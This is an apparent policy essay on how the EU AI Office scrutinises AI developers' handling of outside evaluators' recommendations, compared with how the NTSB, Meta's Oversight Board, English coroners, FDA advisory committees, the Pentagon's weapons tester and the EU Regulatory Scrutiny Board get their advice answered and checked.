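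Two of the subjects directly concern outside evaluators. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission was interested in how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. She did not name the companies. Not every developer received the request, because the Office was already in close contact with some of them.

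The question about recommendations matters because it lets the Commission find out whether a company has any regular way of dealing with advice, while the code requires an explanation of how evaluators influenced a particular release. A developer that fails to answer can expect another request and then a fine, and it can also be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Office treats such information as confidential, though, so evaluators may not find out what a developer has told the Office about their recommendations.

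The Office next turned to the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen again mentioned "external evaluation" as one of the subjects.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel had helped to write questions for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

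The outside investigation of the OpenAI incident excluded the company's planned fixes. The Office can now use the question about changes to ask OpenAI what it fixed, and can ask for evidence if the answer is unconvincing. That would help verify the fix, though the public might still see neither the answer nor the evidence.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

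The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research activities, and legal experts doubt that it applies to events during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The scope of the exemption will also matter to evaluators who study models that developers use only internally. If it is broad, the Office may be unable to make a developer act on a concern until the model is nearly ready for sale.

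### Who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator

The code requires an evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Someone still has to decide what counts as dependence. METR's free model access and Apollo's plan to sell safety tools are hard cases. Even an ordinary fee could create some dependence if one developer provided most of an evaluator's income.

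The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July. The European Commission reports that the experts gave positive feedback but also raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence. The Office has described its views as provisional. The criteria are for evaluators whom developers hire, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which announced the workshop in June, excluded the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission might appoint for its own evaluations.

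A public score for evaluators would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak or friendly one and present the result as independent. It would also help good evaluators refuse poor terms, since a contract that gave the developer too much control could lower their score. But strict rules could disqualify many of the few organisations with the necessary skills, and more developers could then truthfully say they had found nobody suitable.

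The Office plans another workshop in January 2027, on embedded assessments. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about what evaluators may publish, on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. It has no question about what the developer should do with the findings. The list is only illustrative, though, so participants could still propose a deadline for developers to respond to them.

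### Does too much rest on the developer's word?

Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have pressed EU leaders to enforce these rules in full. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results and how much computing power developers use. They also want the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use all its stronger powers as necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

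The hospital example supports their objection. The developer chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model, selects the evaluator and writes the report. METR's reviews of Anthropic show why this is a problem even with an honest company, since some mistakes emerged only after METR got more details. The AI Office can also ask for details, but it needs enough skilled staff to know what to ask for.

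Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has recently gained some scientific help, including the panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But panel members mainly give advice and cannot replace full-time staff who read every Model Report closely.

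The Commission maintains that it has the powers it needs and is using them. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It also regards the compliance dialogues as a way to assess developers, so it would deny that it simply takes their word.

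A false declaration to the AI Office is riskier than one in a voluntary system card, because the Office can demand the underlying evidence and impose a large fine. That threat probably makes some companies more honest in their declarations, even if the Office checks only a few. But by early December the Office had publicly confirmed only requests for information in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and the threat will lose its force if the Office never carries it out.

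### Two sets of answers

The four questions have different answers for the AI Office and for everyone else.

| Question | For the AI Office | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concern published? | The Office gets the relevant results and, where confidentiality allows, the evaluator's report | Perhaps, in a summary or if the evaluator may publish |
| Must the developer answer it? | Yes, by explaining whether and how it informed the release decision, but not point by point | No |
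| Is the answer published? | The Office can read it in the Model Report | The developer doesn't have to publish it |
| Does anyone else check the change? | The Office can test the model, but no rule obliges it to do so | Only if the Office or an evaluator checks it and publishes the result |

The AI Office could tell the public more about how developers treat outside recommendations without needing a new law. It has already asked developers about this. It could next ask each signatory to list the recommendations it received for a model and its decision on each, then publish only the totals. The totals would reveal no trade secrets or methods of attack, and evaluators could compare them with their own records.

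## What happens in other fields when advice must be answered in public?

The EU's AI Office can ask a developer what it did about an outside recommendation, but it keeps the answer confidential. Three older arrangements make the answer public, though none can force the recipient to follow the advice. US law requires the Transportation Department to reply to recommendations from accident investigators. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to answer recommendations from an Oversight Board that it funds. Coroners in England and Wales can require a written reply from anyone who may be able to prevent further deaths.

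### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It publishes its view of the cause and recommends changes to the regulators, airlines, manufacturers and others who could make them. Congress moved it out of the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could judge the department independently. The NTSB cannot enforce its advice. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients: "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

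The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond formally in writing to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether he or she will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything accepted and reasons for anything refused. The NTSB must then put the recommendation and the response in a free public database. An order from the department, DOT (2026), shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

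This section of the law covers only the Secretary and, through the Secretary, agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB asks everyone else to meet the same deadlines and to send an update at least once a year.

It then gives every recommendation a status. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen, of which these matter most here.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
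| Open, await response | The NTSB has not yet had a reply |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans something that would satisfy the recommendation |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or is too slow, and the NTSB is still pressing it |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB recommended |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and the NTSB thinks further discussion is pointless |
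| Closed, no response received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the NTSB that the advice was mistaken, or was already complying |

The NTSB assigns each recommendation's status, so a recipient cannot close one by declaring it finished. In one case, the NTSB asked the US Coast Guard to bring its post-accident testing of civilian staff into line with federal rules. The Coast Guard listed its new policies and requested closure. The NTSB found that the policies allowed testing of civilian staff for drugs but not for alcohol, and in 2025 it closed the recommendation and marked the Coast Guard's response unacceptable.

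The FAA had a similar experience when the NTSB recommended that it remind inspectors of its guidance on airlines going through upheavals such as mergers or high staff turnover. The FAA pointed to a daily broadcast to its employees and considered the matter complete. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the broadcast predated the recommendation and did not emphasise the guidance. A reader who saw only the two replies would have found both adequate.

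### A missing lock ring

A successful recommendation can also take years. On 4 September 2022, a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal part of the tail. Without the ring, a nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

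The NTSB issued recommendation A-23-6 about the ring. De Havilland Canada, the manufacturer, rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. Previously, they had to judge whether the old ring was still sound. In response to two related recommendations, the company also clarified the assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* records that the agency closed all three recommendations as acceptable on 15 April 2026, three years and seven months after the crash.

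An outsider can follow this from the fault to the new wording in the manual, but the closure does not show whether every mechanic now replaces the ring.

### How often recipients follow the NTSB's advice

The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, and it reports that recipients carried out 82% of them. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, so 90% were acceptable. Its website lists lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, without an explanation for the difference, but the acceptable share is similar, at 88%.

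These rates exclude recommendations that are still open, which include many of the worst disagreements. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the responses of Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard unacceptable on 197 open recommendations. It closed only 7 recommendations to them as unacceptable that year.

The Federal Railroad Administration's record shows how misleading an acceptance rate can be. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the agency, all as acceptable, so the agency's acceptance rate for the year was 100%, but it also had 38 open recommendations with unacceptable responses. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the agency had acted on 5 of 81 recommendations.

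The NTSB has described its 82% figure both as a share of the recommendations it has closed and as a share of all those it has issued. NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* uses the second description, which would mean that recipients had carried out over a thousand more recommendations. A share of closed recommendations is more plausible, because the same report lists 1,143 recommendations as still open in September 2025.

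The FAA's record is worse than the overall rate. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues analysed the 1,396 aviation recommendations the NTSB had sent the FAA since 2000 in *Up in the Air*. Nearly a quarter had been either closed as unacceptable or replaced with a new recommendation after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, about one in three had an unacceptable response, and fifteen had been open for more than a decade.

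One of the open recommendations, A-16-34, asks the FAA to require flight data recorders and a programme to monitor the data on all charter and other for-hire flights. The NTSB issued it in 2016 after a crash in Akron, Ohio, and has repeated it five times after later accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Recorders might not have saved them, but the case shows that a recipient can publicly resist the same advice through several fatal accidents.

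In the FAA's defence, Randy Babbitt, who used to run it, told Featherston and colleagues that the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes, while the FAA must show that the benefits of a costly new rule justify the expense. The word "cost" appears in the correspondence on 90 of the recommendations where the NTSB found the FAA's response unacceptable. Some of those refusals may well be right. Because the letters are public, outsiders can see that cost is often part of the disagreement and argue about whether the FAA has weighed it properly.

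### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days. This duty comes from the charter Meta wrote for the Board, not from a statute, so the arrangement resembles an AI developer's voluntary commitments more closely than the NTSB's does.

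Meta also pays for the Board through a trust, and it cannot take the money back. In 2024 it added $30 million, enough to fund the Board through 2027. The Board therefore doesn't need Meta's approval for each year's budget, though it will eventually need more money.

The Oversight Board asks Meta for proof of its progress rather than relying on the company's own account. It separates changes that published information demonstrates from changes that Meta only reports. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status as of 18 August 2025.

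| The Board's category | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information demonstrates full implementation | 60 |
| Published information demonstrates partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports that it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying whether it was feasible | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

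The Board reports that 74% of its 317 recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The figures are approximate, since the first four rows of the table total about 77% and the whole table totals 315 recommendations. But published information demonstrates full implementation of only 19%, or 34% if partial implementation counts.

Meta reports a still higher figure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), where it says it committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility commits a company to very little. The share of the Board's advice that Meta has adopted is therefore four fifths if these commitments count, but one fifth if only demonstrably completed recommendations do.

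The lower figure is also too harsh, because some changes take years and some of the work Meta reports without proof is presumably real. Since the previous annual report, the number of recommendations with published proof of full implementation had risen by 15, and the number with proof of partial implementation by 17.

### Two recommendations to Meta

The Board tracked how one of its recommendations affected users. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to allow it unless the post praised such a person or contained signs of violence, and Meta changed its policy to permit more of these posts.

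The Board's own data team then compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts with more than 50,000 views each. It found 19.5% more posts a day containing the word in the later period. This is better evidence than a revised policy document because it concerns what people could actually post. It isn't conclusive, since news from the Middle East might also have made the word more common. The team also relied on a research tool that Meta controls, the Meta Content Library, to collect the posts.

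Meta's handling of two recommendations about that tool is less encouraging. Researchers and journalists had used another Meta tool, CrowdTangle, to study how posts spread. The Board recommended that Meta give former CrowdTangle users access to the Content Library within three weeks of applying. It said in advance that it would count this as a success if Meta sent it a list of those users and the time each had waited, and at least 75% had waited three weeks or less.

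Meta launched a new application portal and declined to share the list, citing privacy. It changed its commitment from "assessing feasibility" to "implementing in part", marked the recommendation complete, and said it would provide no further updates. Privacy may justify withholding names, but Meta could have published the waiting times without them.

For the second recommendation, the Board's test was a survey in which at least 75% of researchers agreed that they could reasonably do their work with the new tool. Meta replied that it had collected feedback and kept a public list of improvements. It marked this recommendation complete too, without reporting any survey results. If the Board had simply asked Meta to improve researchers' access, without attaching a test to each recommendation, Meta's replies would have looked like success.

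The Board has had less influence on Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended its US fact-checking programme in favour of a system in which users add notes to misleading posts. Meta's duty to answer the Board within 60 days did not give the Board a say before the change. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that in April the Board called the decision hasty and recommended that Meta study how well the new system worked. At the end of the year, Meta was still assessing whether it was feasible to compare the notes with professional fact-checking.

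### Coroners in England and Wales

A coroner investigates deaths that were violent, unnatural or of unknown cause. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths and the coroner thinks somebody should act, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to send a prevention of future deaths report to a person or organisation with the power to act. The recipient might be a hospital, a company or a government minister.

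The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. The coroner normally identifies the danger and leaves the remedy to the recipient, much as an AI evaluator does when it reports a finding without a recommendation.

The Chief Coroner publishes most of the reports and replies, but nobody classifies the replies as the NTSB does, so there is no official acceptance rate. A coroner cannot order the recipient to act and has no continuing role in checking whether it did what it promised. The law sets no penalty for failing to reply.

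Many recipients appear to reply late or not at all. The epidemiologist Georgia Richards and her colleagues, who collect the reports in a database called the Preventable Deaths Tracker, have repeatedly found reports with no published reply and replies that arrived after the deadline. Some of the missing replies may exist but not have been published on the website, though a grieving family has no way to know that. A legal deadline evidently doesn't ensure a timely reply if nobody enforces it.

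Some reports do lead to lasting change. Natasha Ednan-Laperouse, who was 15, died in 2016 after eating a baguette from the sandwich chain Pret a Manger. She was allergic to sesame, which was baked into the bread but not listed on the packet. The law then did not require shops to put a full label on food they packed on their own premises. After the inquest in 2018, the coroner raised this gap in a report, and the government changed the law. Since October 2021, shops in England have had to put a full list of ingredients on such food.

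This change is unusually easy to confirm because anyone can read the new law and look for the label. It is harder to credit the coroner with it, because Natasha's parents campaigned for the change and the case attracted enormous publicity. A report about a less famous death might contain an equally good idea but receive only a polite reply.

### The four questions

| Question | NTSB | Oversight Board | Coroners |
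|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concern published? | Yes, in a free database | Yes | Usually |
| Must the recipient answer it? | The Transportation Secretary must, within 90 days; the NTSB asks others to | Yes, within 60 days, under Meta's own charter for the Board | Yes, within 56 days, but with no penalty for silence |
| Is the answer published? | Yes | Yes | Usually, if there is one |
| Does anyone else check the change? | The NTSB judges whether the action satisfies its advice | The Board looks for published proof and sometimes measures the effect | The coroner has no duty to |

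All three do better on the first three questions than most arrangements for AI. They differ most on the last, and the coroners' system shows that a duty to reply may achieve little when nobody is assigned to read the reply critically.

### What do the acceptance rates prove?

The NTSB's own figures count against concluding from its 82% that public replies make people take advice. In 2025 it closed 84% of its recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard as acceptable, compared with 94% for everyone else, including companies that the Secretary's duty to reply does not cover.

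Agencies probably seem more stubborn because the NTSB asks them for harder things, not because they have a duty to reply. De Havilland Canada could revise a manual by itself, while the FAA would have to write a regulation, justify its cost and impose it on a whole industry. A rate that counts each of these as one recommendation favors advisers who mostly suggest revisions to manuals.

Advisers can also raise their acceptance rate by recommending only what they expect to be accepted. The NTSB sensibly wants its recommendations to be "actionable, effective, and measurable", but an adviser who took "actionable" too seriously would never propose anything expensive. OpenAI set a similar limit in its review of gpt-oss by asking only for advice it could carry out within 14 business days. The NTSB did not limit itself this way in recommendation A-16-34, and its acceptance rate will be lower if the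 FAA never agrees to it.

The recipient might also have made the change without the advice. When a recipient was already doing what the NTSB recommended, the NTSB closes the item as "reconsidered" and does not count it as an acceptable action. The Oversight Board's 74%, by contrast, includes work that Meta reports it already does, which may be valuable but did not result from the Board's advice.

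Acceptance rates can also understate an adviser's influence, because they leave out changes made without a formal recommendation. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 "safety actions", its term for improvements that follow from its work without a formal recommendation. For example, after a train struck the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching the end of a line from 15 to 5 miles an hour. Anthropic made the same kind of change when it fixed a bug within a day of METR finding it.

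So an acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether advice makes anyone safer, and a poor way to compare advisers. The individual entries are much more useful, because readers can judge both sides' reasoning for themselves. In recommendation A-19-31, for instance, the NTSB wanted one set of national standards for all commercial air tours. The FAA answered that it had extended its requirement for safety management systems to tour operators. The NTSB replied that such a system was no substitute for standards, and closed the item as unacceptable.

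### How far does this carry over to AI?

The NTSB usually makes a recommendation after an accident in which people may have died, and after publishing a detailed account of the cause. The FAA can dispute the remedy, but it can hardly deny that the accident happened. An AI evaluator is more often warning about something that has happened only in a test, and the developer can reasonably reply, as Anthropic did to Apollo, that the test was artificial. The evaluator may also have to keep its most convincing evidence private because it would help an attacker. Publishing the developer's reply would still help, but readers would find it harder to judge who was right than in a dispute between the NTSB and the FAA.

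Aircraft also change slowly. A better maintenance manual for the DHC-3 is worth having even if it takes three and a half years, because operators will still be flying the same aircraft. An AI model may have a successor within months. If a developer took three years to act on a recommendation about one model, the model would probably be obsolete, and the evaluator would have to ask whether the advice applied to its replacement. AI evaluators would need to carry unresolved recommendations from one model to the next, as METR has partly done in its repeated reviews of Anthropic.

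The deadlines would also have to be shorter. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days after Apollo first got access to it, so a reply after 56, 60 or 90 days, or even the NTSB's 30 days for urgent cases, would have come after the launch. Advisers who speak before an approval, as some do in medicine, have a natural deadline, but accident investigators and coroners do not. For AI, requiring a short reply before release and a fuller one later would be more realistic than setting a single deadline.

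Recipients can act quickly when they want to. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued 50 more when it finished its investigation in January 2026. Six months later, Homendy (2026) was still publicly pressing for action on the recommendations that were still open, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*.

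Meta is a closer comparison than the FAA because it is a technology company that can change its products overnight, it voluntarily accepted the duty to reply, and it holds most of the data that would show whether a change worked. The Board's experience suggests that an AI evaluator should write down, with each recommendation, what evidence would show that the developer had carried it out. This would add a sentence or two to each recommendation and make it much harder for the developer to call unfinished work complete.

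## What happens in other fields when advisers speak before an approval?

Unlike the NTSB and the coroners, an AI evaluator usually reports while the decision-maker can still change its plans. Three kinds of public adviser work at a similar stage. Outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs, a Pentagon official reports on whether new weapons work, and a board in Brussels reviews the evidence behind draft EU laws. In each case, the decision-maker can overrule the advice. The FDA, the best studied of the three decision-makers, seldom overrules its advisers. But all three have found ways to receive less advice, which is easier than rejecting it in public.

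### Votes on new drugs

The FDA can consult an advisory committee about a drug. The committee is made up of independent medical and scientific experts, along with some patient, community and industry representatives. Members discuss the evidence and usually vote, for instance on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. The law requires these meetings to be public except in rare cases, so patients, doctors and investors learn what the committee thinks before the FDA decides.

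Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed the minutes of 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and looked up what the FDA did afterwards. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a later decision, the FDA acted as the committee advised in 262, or 88%. For new drugs, how often the FDA's decisions match the votes depends on how long after the vote one checks.

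| When the researchers checked | After a vote for approval | After a vote against approval |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | FDA had approved 127 of 149 drugs (85%) | FDA had not approved 58 of 66 drugs (88%) |
| 30 November 2022 | FDA had approved 142 of 147 drugs (97%) | FDA had not approved 40 of 60 drugs (67%) |

The second row leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.

By the end of the study, the FDA had approved a third of the drugs its advisers had voted against, but had failed to approve only 3% of those they had supported. This gap probably overstates the agency's preference for positive advice, because it followed negative votes more closely in the first year after the vote. When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, it typically took about 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one. A company can run another trial in two years, and the new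 results might have changed the advisers' minds too.

The FDA asked its advisory committees to vote a second time on only eight new drugs, six of which had failed the first vote. All six passed the second vote, and the FDA approved them. It approved another 20 drugs after a negative vote without holding a second one. A second vote is the committees' closest equivalent to an AI evaluator's retest, and both happen only if the decision-maker wants them.

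In a few cases, the FDA overrode the committee without relying on new evidence. The committee voted that the FDA should wait for trial results before approving two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results were available.

Daval and colleagues are cautious about what the 88% means. The advisers may persuade the FDA, or they may be good at predicting its decisions. The agency may also arrange meetings to favour the decision it wants. The study cannot separate these explanations, so the agreement rate has much the same weakness as the NTSB's acceptance rate.

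### Aducanumab

The best-known override concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed to be failing. A later analysis suggested that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly, but the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

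The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval. This pathway allows a drug onto the market based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA published a statement explaining why it thought this was enough.

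Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, told the New York Times that this "might be the worst approval decision" he could remember the FDA making, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022). Kesselheim also worked on the study of committee votes. His views may have influenced its criticisms of the FDA, though its counts come from public records.

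The members who resigned also objected to how the FDA had used them. At the meeting, the agency told the committee that it was not treating the reduction in amyloid as evidence that the drug worked, but it later based the approval on that reduction. The FDA could therefore reasonably say that it had answered a different question from the one the committee voted on. But it had seven months between the meeting and the approval to ask the committee about the new argument.

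The committee's vote did not stop the approval, but it let everyone see on the day of the approval that the decision went against the committee's advice. It also gave doctors and insurers a public, expert reason for doubt. In 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, limited its coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug, and said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The vote probably contributed to the drug's commercial failure, but the conflicting trials and the high price would have hurt sales anyway.

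Publishing a warning early is most useful when somebody other than the decision-maker can act on it. Apollo's advice against deploying the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot became public only on the day Anthropic released the model, so customers had no time to study it before the release. They could still have acted on it afterward, but most don't have an insurer that checks the evidence before agreeing to pay.

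### Fewer meetings

The FDA held 50 drug advisory committee meetings in 2012, but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication reports that 55% of newly approved drugs had gone to a committee in 2010, compared with 6% in 2021. Open disagreement between the FDA and its committees also became rarer over much the same period. The Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes a study that found only six approvals against a negative vote from 2017 to 2022.

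So the agency nearly always followed its advisers while consulting them about fewer and fewer drugs. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* concludes that the FDA avoids reconvening committees before controversial reversals in order to protect its reputation. That is possible, but Daval and colleagues did not measure motives, and they also suggest more ordinary explanations. Meetings take a lot of work to prepare, the pandemic disrupted the agency, and it may rely more on its own reviewers. In an interview with AJMC (2024), Daval described only limited cases in which the FDA must explain not holding a meeting.

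*No more FDA adcomm votes* (Brennan, 2023) reported that the FDA's commissioner had said there might be fewer votes at future advisory committee meetings. A meeting without a vote can still be informative, and may produce a better discussion, but it gives the public no clear result to compare with the decision.

By December 2025 the FDA had convened ad hoc panels whose members had "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest" on subjects the administration cared about, according to a researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The researcher also saw a lot of uncertainty about whose views now counted. An agency that chooses its advisers for their opinions will rarely need to override them, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that it heeds advice. AI developers choose their own evaluators, so the same doubt applies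 to any record of a developer agreeing with them.

### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing, including the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the Director some unusual protections. The armed services cannot start operational testing of a major weapon until the Director approves the test plan in writing. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test. The Director then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat".

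The Pentagon first buys a weapon in small batches, a stage known as low-rate initial production. It may not make the final decision to move beyond this stage until the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees in Congress have received the Director's report. Congress must get exactly the same report as the Secretary, who can add comments but cannot edit it.

Once Congress has the report, the Pentagon can buy a weapon that the Director found unsuitable, and the Secretary doesn't have to explain why. The law requires the Pentagon to wait for the Director's report before deciding, and it lets Congress see the report. Congress can then question officials or refuse to fund the purchase.

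The waiting rule may achieve little when it applies late, as it did with the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, the month after the Director's office sent Congress its final test report. Much of that report is classified, but the office had publicly reported that the F-35 fleet was less reliable and harder to maintain than the armed services expected. By the time of the approval, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered nearly a thousand of the aircraft to the United States and its allies.

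The Pentagon had good reasons to continue, since its squadrons already depended on the F-35 and it had no replacement ready. But that was partly because it had bought so many of the jets before the report arrived. An AI developer could end up in the same position if a rule applied only to public release. By the time an evaluator's report was due, the developer might already have used the model internally for months or given it to large customers.

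### Cutting the tester's staff

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Director's office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified them by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The cut in actual staff was smaller, because the office had only 94 staff, including military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

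The number of weapons programmes under the Director's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes, but officials had decided that others no longer needed oversight.

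The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), credits the changes with streamlining some processes. But the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know well, and lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The staff told GAO that soldiers were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

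They also worried that the armed services could avoid testing requirements by using a faster purchasing route. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Hegseth could reduce the Director's influence without overruling any reports. The law still requires a report on each major weapon to reach Congress before full production, but a smaller staff with less expertise will find less to put in it. Many AI evaluators face a similar risk. A developer that dislikes critical findings can keep its promise of outside testing but offer three days of access instead of three weeks.

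The public also lost its easiest way to read the Director's findings on 30 July 2026, when the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern has some basis, because many small facts can reveal more together than separately. But the reports were unclassified, and copies existed elsewhere.

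The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report, and the other requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. POGO also found that the files still opened at their old addresses in mid-August, so the removal inconvenienced ordinary readers more than it would have hindered a foreign intelligence service.

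### The board that reviews draft EU laws

When the European Commission plans an important law, the responsible department writes an impact assessment, which sets out the problem, the options, and their likely costs and benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then judges the quality of the evidence in the draft assessment, not whether the law is a good idea. Four of the board's nine full-time members come from outside the Commission.

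The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. The European Commission's *What it does* explains that after a negative opinion, the department must revise the assessment and resubmit it. If the second opinion is also negative, only one of the Commission's vice-presidents can put the proposal to the full Commission, which decides whether to proceed. Negative opinions therefore delay a proposal and send it to more senior people, much as Charnock and colleagues want for evaluators' unresolved concerns.

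The Commission has used the political route. In February 2022, after two negative opinions from the Board, it proposed a law on large companies' responsibility for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. It published a separate reply to the second opinion, so readers could compare the Board's objections with the Commission's answers while the European Parliament and national governments were still debating the proposal.

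The *RSB Annual Report 2023* reports that the Board reviewed 50 impact assessments and 8 evaluations of existing laws that year. These totals show how busy the Board was, but its opinions on individual drafts are better evidence of what a negative opinion changes.

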